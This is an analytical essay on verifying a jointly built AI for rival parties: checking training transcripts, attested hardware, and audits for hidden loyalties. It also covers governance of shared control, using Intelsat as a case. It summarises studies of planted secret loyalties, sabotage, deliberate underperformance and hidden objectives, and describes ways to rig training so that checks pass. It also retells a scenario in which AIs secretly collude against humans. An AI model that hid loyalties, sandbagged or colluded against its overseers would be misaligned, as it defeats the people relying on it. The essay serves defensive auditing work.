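*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a similar commitment for AI. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, which contains the data, code, settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. A verifier then looks for signs that the transcript is false.

The most direct test is to repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next and compare the resulting weights with the reported ones. They won't match exactly, because of tiny differences in how chips carry out calculations. The verifier therefore divides the gap between the two sets of weights by the average distance the weights moved in the two runs. If they moved 10 units in each run and ended half a unit apart, the error is 5 per cent. The parties must agree in advance how much error to accept,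 since a higher limit flags fewer honest runs but leaves more room to cheat.

Repeating all of the training would take as much computation as the original run, so the verifier can rerun only a few segments. Suppose party A reports 1,000 segments and party B reruns ten at random. If A falsified one segment, B has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. If A falsified 200, B has about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one.

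Choi and colleagues improve these odds with a test that needs little computation and covers every segment. They found that a model does unusually well on examples it has just seen, and that this advantage fades as training continues. If A claims to have used certain examples just before a checkpoint, the model should have improved more on them than on similar examples it never saw. Suppose the verifier finds the level of improvement that a tenth of the unseen examples fall below. About a tenth of any examples A skipped would fall below it too, so if only 2 per cent of the claimed examples do, A can have skipped at most about a fifth of them.

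This test can detect missing data, but it can't rule out that A added data, which is the greater concern if B fears a hidden loyalty. To find additions, B would have to rerun the segment that contains them. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that any practical method is nearly certain to miss a change to only a few data points. If a few examples are enough to plant a hidden loyalty, a transcript that passes the checks is weak evidence against one.

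A could also produce a transcript in which every step is genuine but the run as a whole is rigged. It could start from weights close to the ones it wants, or invent and reorder examples so that each step pushes the model towards them. To prevent this, the parties can set the starting weights and the order of the data by a random process that A doesn't control. Two rivals could each contribute a secret number to that process, as they could when rolling a die between separate programs.

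The whole procedure added as little as 1.3 per cent to the computing used for training, or about 13 million dollars on a billion-dollar run if the same proportion held. But the experiments used small language models, the largest with about a billion weights, and the methods have no mathematical guarantee. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates much of its own training material during training. The transcript would then have to include everything the model produced and the score it received, and a rerun would have to reproduce both.

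The transcript also contains everything that A wants to keep from B. Choi and colleagues assume a verifier who may see it all and will keep it safe, and they leave confidentiality to later work. A and B could let a jointly built computer examine the transcript in a sealed room and report only whether it passed. That computer would be an information barrier, and A and B would have to certify and authenticate it as nuclear inspectors do. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests giving this kind of job to an AI intermediary that can't disclose what it sees. It also discusses the related idea of automated negotiation, and says that the security needed for that when the stakes are high isn't possible today.

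### Chips that sign for their work

Attested hardware would let B check the work without entering A's data centre. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip. When the chip loads a program, it calculates the program's hash and uses the key to sign a statement that it is running the program with that hash. B can check the signature from anywhere and compare the hash with the one that both parties approved. If the chip also signs the hashes of the data that went in and the weights that came out, the signatures link the weights to the program and data that produced them.

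This approach requires B to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever physically holds the chip. A manufacturer that kept copies of the keys could sign false statements. An owner with a good laboratory might extract a key or interfere with the chip while it runs. This is a serious problem for two great powers, because one may control the design of the best chips and each will hold some on its own territory. B could dismantle randomly chosen chips, but it would have to understand the design well enough to recognise an alteration.

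Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, say in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that remote attestation is in its early stages. Their draft treaty would halt the development of more capable AI rather than organise a joint project, but it raises the same technical problem. They argue that even if engineers perfected remote attestation, owners could get round it if inspectors didn't know where the chips were, for example by never installing the necessary update. They would therefore start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, and develop tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms later. They also acknowledge that verification risks leaking sensitive information.

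Their plan would forbid anyone to keep more computing power outside monitored sites than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Those chips cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. Partners in a shared AI would want a similar rule. If A can hide enough chips to train another model, it can substitute that model's weights for the agreed ones, or keep the model as an undeclared fallback. Monitoring the joint data centre would not reveal the hidden chips or model.

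The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development together, is more optimistic about the cost. Plan A estimates that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. It estimates that the initial verification hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars, and that verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Engineers still have to develop the equipment on which these cost estimates are based. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, wants technical people to build and test the verification devices and the auditing tools that preserve privacy.

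Plan A also avoids much of the secrecy problem by having developers publish their model designs and training methods, which would make a shared AI much easier to check. But the party in the lead would have to give up the advantage that President Trump said he wanted to protect when he ruled out a joint project with China. The MIRI draft would require less disclosure than Plan A but more inspectors.

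Since no single method is reliable enough, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines six layers of verification, on the chips, elsewhere in the data centre and among its personnel. The methods it covers include signed certificates of what the chips have run, taps on the network, partial reruns, sensors that help to account for the computing done, and programmes for whistleblowers. If each of six layers caught half of all cheating and they failed independently, a cheat would escape all six less than 2 per cent of the time. But they might not fail independently, since one secret instruction could defeat several layers at once if A's companies made the chips, the network taps and the sensors. Whistleblowers are valuable because an engineer who knows about a substitution can report it even if all the equipment is compromised.

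### Cryptographic proofs of computation

Cryptography could in principle remove the need to trust the chips. A would publish hashes of its data and code, train the model, and produce a mathematical proof that running this code on this data gives weights with a certain hash. B could check the proof on its own computer without seeing the data, the code or the weights. A false claim would almost certainly fail the check, even if A had designed every chip in the data centre. This would meet two demands that nuclear inspectors have struggled to reconcile, verifying claims and protecting secrets.

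The obstacle is that producing the proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself, because A has to turn the whole calculation into a form that B can check. Choi and colleagues considered this approach in 2023 and rejected it for training because it was impractically slow. Neither the MIRI draft nor Plan A's published summary offers a way to do it for a frontier model with much less computing, so rivals planning a joint project now should not count on having one.

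They might still use such proofs for smaller jobs. For example, A could prove that one particular answer came from weights with the agreed hash. This proof would cover a single use of the model instead of months of training. If B asked for one at random moments, A would risk being caught each time it ran a substitute. A method that needs less computation is to record the robot's inputs and answers and have a trusted machine rerun some of them. That works well only if engineers can make the model give exactly the same answer twice, a problem that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses separately.

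Proofs also have a limit that faster computers won't remove. A proof about a data file with a certain hash doesn't show what the file contains, so the parties would have to prove facts about its contents separately. They could probably prove simple ones, such as the number of examples or the absence of a particular phrase. Proving that the examples treat both parties fairly would be much harder, because nobody has a formula for fairness.

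### The right procedure can produce the wrong machine

The checks can show B that the data, code and weights have the right hashes, that the chips work as claimed, and that the robot runs the file produced by the agreed training. If every check succeeds, B knows that A followed the procedure but still doesn't know whether the resulting robot serves them both.

Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can be certain how a trained model would act in situations unlike its training. Even if neither party cheated, the robot might learn from perfectly balanced examples to divide its evening fairly, then cook every night once winter comes because none of the examples showed a garden under snow.

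More inspection of the process can't reduce the risk that honest training goes wrong. Suppose B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that A will tamper with the training, and a 5 per cent chance that honest training will produce a robot that neglects B. If checks that catch 90 per cent of tampering find nothing, B should lower its estimate of the chance of tampering to about 1 per cent, but the chance that honest training went wrong is still 5 per cent. Even perfect checks would leave that 5 per cent, so B would now do better to spend its money on testing the robot.

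A could also cheat without breaking the procedure. Suppose A's engineers discover that a certain mixture of harmless-looking examples makes a robot favour whoever talks most about food. They propose the mixture openly, B's engineers see nothing wrong with it, and both parties sign its hash. Every later check will pass, because the robot did learn from exactly this data. The party with more training experience has the advantage, but B can reduce it by training its own small models on the proposed data before signing.

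The records would still help B examine the finished robot. Choi and colleagues note that an auditor who knows what a model learned from can aim the examination better. If B knows that the examples contain a lot about food and very little about winter, it can start by testing the robot on those subjects.

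## Checking the finished model for favouritism

After checking how A's engineers built the robot, B still has to check the robot itself. Suppose it has cooked every evening for a month while B's garden dried out. There are four possible explanations.

| What went wrong | How it could have happened | What the parties would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is vague | It promises each party "a fair share of the evening" and doesn't define fair | Agree on clearer wording |
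| Training missed the specification | It promises half an hour each, but the robot learned to serve whoever speaks first, and A comes home first | Train the robot again on better examples |
| The robot has a hidden loyalty | A's engineers secretly trained it to favour her | Rebuild it under stricter checks, if B still wants the deal |
| The robot has aims of its own | It learned to finish as many tasks as possible, and dinners take less time than flower beds | Stop using it until engineers understand what it is aiming at |

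B sees the same month of dinners in all four cases. If it mistakes a badly written clause for cheating, it may abandon a good deal. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will sign a clearer agreement with a party that cheats. A change in priorities that both parties agreed to in advance can look the same too, so B should first check whether one was due.

The parties can test whether the specification is vague without using the robot. Each gives its own engineers the specification and the same list of 200 imaginary evenings, and the engineers write down what the robot should do on each one. If the two teams disagree about 40 of the evenings, the specification doesn't settle those cases, so nothing the robot does in them could prove a breach. B can compare the robot's answers for the other 160 with the ones the teams agreed on.

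### Swapping the parties' roles

B can check the robot for favouritism by describing a situation, recording its decision, and then presenting the same situation with the parties' roles exchanged. In one version, A asks for dinner and B asks a minute later for the hedge to be cut. In the other, B asks for dinner and A asks a minute later for the hedge to be cut. A robot that serves whoever asks first will cook both times, while a robot loyal to A will cook in the first version and cut the hedge in the second. The tasks and their order are the same in both versions, so they can't explain the loyal robot's change of decision.

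B then counts the pairs in which the same party wins both times. Suppose 60 of 1,000 pairs are like this, and A wins 40 of the 60. If the robot were impartial, each of the 60 would be equally likely to go to either party, and a split at least this uneven would occur a little over 1 per cent of the time. B would have good evidence of bias, even though the robot treated the parties alike in 94 per cent of the pairs.

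This calculation assumes that the specification treats the parties alike. If the specification gives A a priority weight of 0.6, an honest robot will sometimes favour her in both versions. B must then work out how often that should happen and check whether it happens more often.

Swapping names can also miss a bias that follows interests. Suppose the robot puts cooking ahead of gardening, whoever asks. It will pass every test that swaps the names, but if only A wants elaborate dinners, she will get nearly all of its time. A shared AI that put shipping ahead of farming would similarly favour a trading nation over a farming one. B should therefore also run a realistic sample of cases with nothing swapped, score the results with its own utility function, and compare that score with what the agreed policy should have given it.

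Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave a language model a secret loyalty to one politician. The model encouraged users who already held extreme views to take harmful action on that politician's behalf, and otherwise behaved like an ordinary assistant. The researchers ran the same tests with the politician's name and then with four other names swapped in. The model encouraged harmful action 18 per cent of the time for the politician it was loyal to and between 4 and 8 per cent of the time for the others. Without this comparison, an auditor would have overestimated how much of the 18 per cent came from loyalty.

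Another of their models also showed the behaviour for other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations, mostly for those who resembled the first. If B compared A only with A's close allies, it could therefore miss a loyalty that extended to all of them. B also needs an untampered model as a control. In 70 per cent of its conversations, an automated auditor that was told exactly what to look for drew loyal-looking answers from a small model that had not been trained to be loyal.

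### How many clean trials are enough

If a bias shows in a fraction p of decisions, the chance that n independent trials all look clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a bias shows in a fraction p of comparable decisions, B can rule it out at 95 per cent confidence once the chance of it staying hidden in every trial falls to 0.05. For small p, that takes about 3/p clean trials, or about 300 for a bias that shows in 1 of 100 decisions and 30,000 for one that shows in 1 of 10,000. Even after 30,000 clean trials, a robot that made a million decisions a year could favour A in up to a hundred of them. Lamerton and Roger ran only 100 conversations about the wrong politicians on one model and never saw the loyal behaviour, but their 95 per cent interval still allowed a rate of 3.7 per cent.

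The figure of 30,000 applies only if an impartial robot would pass every trial. Language models' answers vary, so even an impartial robot will sometimes favour one party by chance. Suppose an impartial robot favours A in 1 per cent of swapped pairs and B in another 1 per cent, while a biased one favours A in one additional pair per 10,000. B would need about 22 million pairs to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the bias and only a 5 per cent chance of accusing an impartial robot.

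B can avoid much of this noise by looking for conduct that an honest model never shows. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Anthropic's Claude model to sabotage the company's own work and compared them with harmless versions. When graders looked for any flaw that might indicate sabotage, they found some in the harmless versions too, but they found none there when they counted only clear signs, such as destructive actions that no mistake could explain. A strict measure will miss subtle favouritism, but each case it finds is much stronger evidence.

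The trials also have to differ from one another. B learns little more from thirty thousand rewordings of one quarrel over dinner than from a single trial. And no number of trials gives B evidence about situations that nobody tested. If the robot favours A only when the parties argue about selling the house, tests that never mention a sale won't detect the favouritism.

B can therefore learn more by choosing cases well than by adding more of them. Suppose that disputes over the house make up one decision in 1,000 and the robot sides with A in 70 per cent of them. B would need about 4,300 randomly chosen trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing this at least once, but three trials about the house would be enough. B should mostly test the decisions in which it has most to lose, even if they are rare. However, cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains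 a model can plant some kinds of behaviour that no efficient testing will find.

### Loyalties that researchers planted

Researchers usually test auditing methods on models in which they have planted a bias themselves, so that they know the right answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. Some of these behaviours resemble what a rival would fear. One is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another is giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally, and a third is arguing against AI regulation whenever a specific law comes up.

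An AI auditor investigated each model sixteen times with each set of tools. Each time, it made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58 per cent with the best tool, which had another AI write many varied passages for the model to continue.

The auditor's success varied widely with how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, it was 51 per cent for one training method and 22 per cent for another. On the harder group of models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. B would not know whether a loyalty planted by A resembled those in the easier or the harder group.

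The favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers was hard to find because it depended on who was asking. The auditor rarely noticed it when talking to the model, and tools for examining the model's internals didn't help. Another tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, and some of the users it wrote claimed to work at Anthropic. This led the auditor to compare how the model treated staff from different companies. It then identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. B could also have the shared AI write users' messages, and check whether A's officials turn up unusually often.

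Lamerton and Roger measured how much it helps an auditor to know what to look for. They tested five methods, with thirty attempts at each. When the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties, every method failed on every model. Every method also failed when the auditor knew what triggered the loyalty but not whom it served. Once the auditor knew the name of the politician it served, direct questions revealed the loyalty in 10 to 17 per cent of attempts on the three main models.

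Rivals start with this advantage, since B already knows whom a hidden loyalty would probably serve. At a success rate of 10 per cent, B would have about a 96 per cent chance of at least one success in thirty attempts, if the attempts were independent. But Lamerton and Roger trained three further models on which the best rate was about 3 per cent and most methods found nothing. At that rate, B would need around a hundred attempts to be about as confident, and would have to recognise the three or so that succeeded.

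Tests with planted biases show what auditors can find, but not how often the models that companies release have similar biases. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) comes closer to answering this by testing auditing methods on openly released models whose developers built in censorship that affects every user. A joint project that started from one party's existing model could inherit biases already in that model.

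### Looking at training data and internals

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known test of auditors, a game in which one team gave a language model a hidden objective. The model learned to exploit known errors in a reward model, a program that scores another model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four found it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the investigators could combine tests of behaviour, inspection of internals and analysis of the training data. The successful teams relied heavily on samples of that data, and the team without access to it failed.

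That is difficult for rivals, because training data is among the things A most wants to keep from B. A sealed computer that both sides had examined could search the data on B's behalf. But B's auditors would need to ask it new questions as their suspicions developed, and each answer could reveal something about A's methods.

Later audits of the same model used AI systems as investigators. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI investigator solved the game in 13 per cent of attempts and tended to fix on its early guesses. Running many investigators side by side and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. Four investigators would have been enough to reach that rate if their mistakes had been independent and someone could always have recognised the right answer, so the extra ones probably repeated each other's errors or buried the right answer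 among wrong ones. Success again depended on searching the training data and inspecting the model's internals. Anthropic warns that it developed the investigator on the same game, so the results may be better than they would be elsewhere.

B could also have an AI search the training data for planted examples. Lamerton and Roger asked a language model to rate, on a scale of 1 to 5, how concerning random samples of 100 training conversations were.

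| Share of conversations planted | Conversations given the top rating | Of these, planted |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

In each sample, the rating model gave top marks to roughly two-fifths of the expected number of planted conversations, and to two harmless ones. The samples were very small, but they show why rare examples are a problem. If A had planted 100 examples among a million, the rating model would, at the same rates, flag about 40 of them along with 20,000 harmless ones. A single planted example would be enough to expose A, if B's staff could pick it out. The planted conversations in this experiment also urged people towards extreme acts, and examples that merely favoured one country would be harder to notice.

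Inspecting a model's internals means studying the numbers it computes while processing text. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks these numbers down into features people can often name, such as criticism of governments. On one *AuditBench* model that opposed AI regulation, the auditor discovered this opposition in one of sixteen attempts by conversation alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because it saw features related to AI governance and so asked the model about AI policy.

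Overall, tools of this kind did less well than the best conversational ones. Sometimes the auditor had the evidence but missed the conclusion. In one case the features pointed to the format of programming tests, which the model was secretly cheating on, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. Another tool altered the model's internals to make it more honest, and the success rate fell to 22 per cent. The models often confessed to misconduct they had not engaged in, and the auditor followed the false leads. If a model shared by rivals falsely confessed loyalty to A, that could end the project.

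The conversational tools work well, which helps a party that wants to protect its weights. To use them, B needs to run the model on any text it likes, and A could allow this on a guarded machine without handing over a copy.

A newer method gets the model to describe itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) took many versions of one model, each with a known planted behaviour, and trained a small set of extra weights that made every version report its own behaviour. They then attached these weights to models with behaviours not used in the training. On *AuditBench*, an auditor with this tool succeeded 59 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for the next best tool in their comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58 per cent for their own best tool, so the improvement may be slight.

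With the adapter, a replica of the model from Marks's game named 16 of 52 related habits, compared with two without it, but it never named the objective behind them. Similarly, B might learn that the robot praises A's cooking and puts off weeding without learning that it is loyal to A. Those habits alone could be enough for B to reject it.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on models from the UK's AI Security Institute that deliberately performed below their ability. A shared AI that did this only for B would be a serious case of favouritism, and ten earlier methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the adapter, 33 per cent of the models' answers reported deliberate underperformance, compared with about 16 per cent for other misbehaving models. Such a report should therefore only about double the odds B gives to deliberate underperformance.

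In one of their experiments, researchers added a behaviour after training the adapter, and the model reported it in 22 to 26 per cent of answers. When the original model already had the behaviour, the rate was 8 to 10 per cent. The researchers tested only two behaviours, but if the pattern holds, a loyalty already present in a model from A's laboratory would be harder to find than one that A added later. B would then do better to insist on training a new model from scratch than to start from A's, even if it costs much more.

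### AI inspectors

A shared AI would make more decisions than people could read, so both parties would probably use other AIs to inspect it. Treutlein and colleagues tested this on their three saboteurs and two harmless models. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with the models and wrote a report on each model. Its reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur, but a human researcher who read the most suspicious conversations identified all five models correctly within two hours.

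The automated auditor had usually judged individual conversations correctly, but averaging its results over thousands of conversations hid what it had found. B should therefore insist on seeing the worst cases as well as the overall score. The test was also easier than the one B would face, because the researchers had not trained the models to conceal their sabotage, and the models sometimes damaged work unrelated to Anthropic.

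B would also have to decide whose inspector to believe. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues supports separate verification by the United States and China because, when trust is low, each must be able to check compliance to its own satisfaction. But two inspectors of a shared AI could reach opposite verdicts. In the AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the American president orders two companies' AIs to examine each other. One is trying to expose the other, which is more capable and hostile to its makers. After a week of tests that humans could not have designed alone, the scientists still find the results ambiguous.

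The parties could reduce this problem by giving weight only to findings that people can reproduce. If B's inspector claims that the robot favours A, the inspector should produce the pairs of cases that show this, so that A's engineers can rerun them. A finding of no favouritism is harder to confirm, because the inspector can show only that it found none where it looked.

B should be cautious even when both inspectors approve the machine. If each misses 40 per cent of hidden loyalties and their errors are independent, together they will miss only 16 per cent. But if both inspectors were built from the same model or trained on much the same data, they may miss the same loyalties, and 40 per cent would still go undetected.

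Inspectors may also share an interest with each other. The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, AI 2027, gives an extreme example. In the ending where the race continues, the United States and China halt their arms build-up in 2029 by agreeing to replace their AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1. The two AIs, which have secretly agreed to support each other against humans, propose the plan and design the successor together. Consensus-1 is supposed to want both countries and everyone else to flourish, and international monitors watch as America replaces the old system on its chips. But its real aims are a compromise between those of the two AIs. It serves neither country, and it kills most of humanity the following year.

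The story shows how the fourth kind of failure could escape every comparison between the parties, though not how likely this is. Consensus-1 has no reason to favour America over China, so B could swap their roles any number of times and find no favouritism. Agreement between the two national AIs wouldn't be reassuring either, because the successor suits them both. To detect this failure, the parties would have to check whether each gets what the specification promises, as well as whether they are treated alike.

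According to the scenario, a jointly designed AI is impossible today but should be easy to build once somebody has solved the alignment of superintelligent systems, since a developer who can align an AI to a specification can align it to a treaty. In the story, the governments let their AIs design the successor without having solved that problem.

Rivals could at least measure their inspectors' skill with games like the one Marks and colleagues ran. Each side would plant loyalties in some copies of a test model and ask the other side's inspector to pick them out from clean copies. If B's inspector found all of 20 planted loyalties and flagged none of the clean copies, B could be 95 per cent confident that the inspector would find at least 86 per cent of loyalties of that kind. A might save its best method for the real model, so B should also plant loyalties to test its own inspector. These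 tests would measure the inspector's skill, but B would still need other grounds for believing that the inspector was on its side.

### What a clean audit would justify

If B tests the decisions it cares about most, searches the training data, uses several inspectors and finds nothing, it can reasonably conclude that the robot does not favour A openly or often in the situations B tried. B could still have missed a hidden loyalty, because auditors looking for planted behaviour often failed to find it, even in models much smaller and simpler than a shared AI would be.

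How much the audit should reassure B depends on B's starting estimates, which in the previous section were 10 per cent for tampering and 5 per cent for honest failure. Suppose the audit would expose half of all planted loyalties and four-fifths of honest failures, which are easier to find because nobody has tried to hide them. Both rates are guesses, and the first may be too high given the results on the harder *AuditBench* models.

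| | Chance that A tampered | Chance that honest training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Before any checks | 10% | 5% |
| After a clean audit alone | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| After clean checks on the building process alone | 1% | 5% |
| After both | 0.5% | 1% |

B would be unwise to rely on only the audit or only the checks on training, because the audit is better at ruling out honest mistakes and the checks are better at ruling out tampering.

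Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the stakes. The odds that the robot is sound are about 14 to 1 after a clean audit alone, and about 63 to 1 after both kinds of check. At 14 to 1, B should accept the deal only if its loss from a bad robot would be less than 14 times its gain from a good one. A household could accept the risk in either case, since the worst outcome is a neglected garden. A state that had given the machine control of its defences could lose far more than 63 times what it hoped to gain, and even a clean audit would not justify giving up its power to stop the machine.

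## Votes, keys and changes once the AI is running

Suppose the checks satisfy B and the robot starts work. A few months later the owners put up a greenhouse, which the specification doesn't mention. A thinks time spent there should come out of B's gardening half hour, but B thinks it should come out of A's cooking half hour, because the tomatoes end up in A's dinners. Whoever decides how the specification applies to the greenhouse also decides how much of the robot's time each party gets.

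Updates can reopen the bargain too. A robot that nobody retrained would soon be worse than the ones in the shops. But a new version may treat the parties differently, so they have to check it again and decide what to do if one of them dislikes it. The parties' fallbacks also keep changing, as they did during construction. With fallbacks of 10 and 5, the equal-gains rule gave A 21.7 and B 16.7. If A grows richer and her fallback rises to 20, the same rule would give her 25 and B only 10, so she has a reason to renegotiate. B may also want to renegotiate if it has lost a bet over the facts.

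### Dividing up control

The parties can't foresee every dispute, but they can agree in advance who will hold which powers over the robot.

| Right | What the parties must settle | What A could do if she alone held it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Who may give orders, and for how many hours | Keep the robot busy so that B never gets a turn |
| Change | Who may retrain the robot or reword the specification | Rewrite the deal |
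| Copy | Who may duplicate the weights | Run a second robot that works only for her |
| Stop | Who can switch the robot off | Threaten to switch it off unless B gives way |
| Leave | What a departing owner takes along | Walk out with the robot |

The right to copy the AI's weights can matter more than any vote. If only A may copy them, she can leave with a robot of her own and take the whole cake, worth 30 to her, and B can offer her nothing better. If both may copy them, the deal lasts only while one shared robot suits them better than two separate ones. If neither may copy them, both lose a lot by leaving. That holds the deal together, but it also makes it frightening to be the party with the worse fallback.

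The parties also need the physical means to use their formal rights. If the robot's computer is in A's locked study, B can change the robot only when A opens the door.

### Voting on a repair

Suppose the robot develops a fault that wastes everyone's time. Engineers can repair it without changing the terms, or they can use the repair to shift the robot's priorities towards one party. The table shows how much each party would gain from each option, compared with leaving the fault unrepaired.

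| Option | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the fault | 0 | 0 |
| Plain repair | +3 | +3 |
| Repair that favours A | +5 | −2 |
| Repair that favours B | −2 | +5 |

If every change needs both parties' consent, only the plain repair can pass, but either party can block it. A might refuse to sign unless B grants a separate concession worth 2 points. B would still gain a point by agreeing, so B might give in. B might also refuse, hoping that A is bluffing, and the fault would remain.

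If votes follow ownership and A owns 60 per cent, she can pass the repair that favours her. B is then worse off than if the fault had been left unrepaired, and the same could happen at every later update.

The parties could give a neutral outsider the casting vote. An honest outsider would choose the plain repair. But the difference between the two slanted repairs is worth 7 points to each party, so each has a reason to spend heavily on choosing, bribing or intimidating the outsider.

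The parties could limit the outsider's job to make corrupting the outsider less worthwhile. For example, the outsider might only judge whether a proposed change is a repair, which a simple majority could then pass, or a change of terms, which would need both signatures. A party could still try to pass off a change of terms as a repair, but it would gain less from corrupting an outsider who could not write the change.

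### Who can switch it off

If either party can stop the robot alone, each can threaten to do so. Under the original deal, each would lose 11.7 points for every week without the robot, so neither threat is very believable. Once A's fallback has risen to 20, she would lose only 1.7 points a week, while B would still lose 11.7. She could then credibly threaten to stop the robot unless she gets better terms.

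If the robot stops only when both turn their keys, A can't threaten B this way, but the robot may stop too late in an emergency. Suppose each party has a 90% chance of recognising a real emergency in time and a 5% chance each year of panicking over a false alarm. If their judgements are independent, the two arrangements compare as follows.

| | Either can stop the robot | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
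| Chance that a real emergency goes unstopped | 1% | 19% |
| Chance of a needless stop in a year | 10% | 0.25% |

The real gap could be wider, because if the robot is harming only B, A may see the danger and still not use her key.

One compromise is to let either party pause the robot for a week, provided it compensates the other for the loss. It would get the compensation back if an inspection confirmed the danger. A would then lose about 13.3 points a week by carrying out her threat, instead of 1.7, and B could ignore the threat because B would lose nothing. A party that sincerely feared a disaster would still pause the robot. But the parties would need a rule for what happens at the end of the week if they disagree about the inspection. Restarting the robot would favour a party that wrongly saw no danger, while keeping it off would let either party block it indefinitely.

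If a machine could do permanent harm, missing an emergency is far worse than stopping it needlessly, which argues for letting either side stop it, though needless stops might be the bigger problem for a household. The parties would then need a simpler backup for anything that can't safely go without the machine, such as a power grid, because otherwise nobody would dare to stop it.

### How Intelsat's members shared control

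In 1964 the United States and a group of mostly allied countries founded Intelsat to own and run a worldwide communications satellite system. Its members were far less hostile to each other than the rivals who might share an AI, but they were very unequal, and they wrote down in detail how they would share control.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) set out the first terms, which gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the costs. The United States had 61 per cent of the votes, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. The US could win an ordinary vote alone, but a meeting could not begin unless other members holding at least 8.5 per cent of the votes were present.

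At Intelsat, fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite, the budget and large contracts, needed 12.5 points more than the largest member's own vote. The US therefore needed support from some allies, and the allies could not pass these decisions without the US. If the members did not agree within sixty days on certain matters, such as launches and particular contracts, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 between them. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) points out that the European members could therefore delay such a decision but not block it permanently. A shared AI could use a similar rule for repairs, requiring wide agreement at first and less after a deadline. With only two parties, though, any lower requirement would let one of them act alone.

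New members would take their shares from everyone in proportion, but together they could receive no more than 17 per cent. This cap kept the American share above 50 per cent however many countries joined.

The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and a conference within three months of the report. Forethought explains that the US promised to renegotiate in exchange for a quick deal on favourable terms. The US cared most about the early choices, above all which kind of satellite to build, and everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink.

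The old terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so the US benefited from delay. The members had hoped for permanent arrangements by January 1970, but these took effect only in February 1973. The new arrangements also needed approval from two-thirds of the members, together holding two-thirds of the shares. The US could therefore have blocked them, but it agreed to give up its majority.

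The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) sets out the new terms. A member's investment share now followed its use of the satellites, but no one on the Board of Governors could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and the Board shared any excess equally among the other governors. A substantive decision needed either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. At the 40 per cent limit, the US needed at least three other governors with nearly 27 per cent between them to pass a measure. To be certain of blocking one, it needed three other governors to withhold their votes too, because on a board of twenty any seventeen could overrule it.

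Intelsat also had two larger bodies, in which every member had one vote and substantive decisions needed a two-thirds majority. The American company COMSAT, which had managed the satellites from the start, kept that job for only six more years.

Procedural questions on the Board needed only a simple majority, with one vote per governor, so members could gain a lot by getting a question classed as procedural. The chairman decided whether a question was procedural, but two-thirds of the governors present could overrule that decision. The owners of a shared AI would argue in the same way over which changes count as repairs.

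Under the 1964 terms, a member could easily leave Intelsat by giving three months' notice and paying its share of any contracts already signed. But it could not use inventions from jointly funded contracts to build a rival system, because the members had agreed to use them only for Intelsat's satellites. The sharing did not cover rockets, so the US kept the technology that the others most needed to manage alone. The 1971 agreement made it easier to set up separate satellites. A member had to consult Intelsat first, but Intelsat could only make recommendations.

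The US could accept losing a vote in Intelsat, because its armed forces had their own satellites and a bad decision would mainly cost money. A state that depended on a shared AI for its security would find a 40 per cent limit much harder to accept.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States and the Soviet Union faced higher stakes in 1946, when only the US had atomic bombs. On 14 June, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority should own or manage all atomic activity that could threaten world security. Under his plan, the US would hand over its knowledge in stages. It would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after an adequate system of control was working. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a state that broke the agreement.

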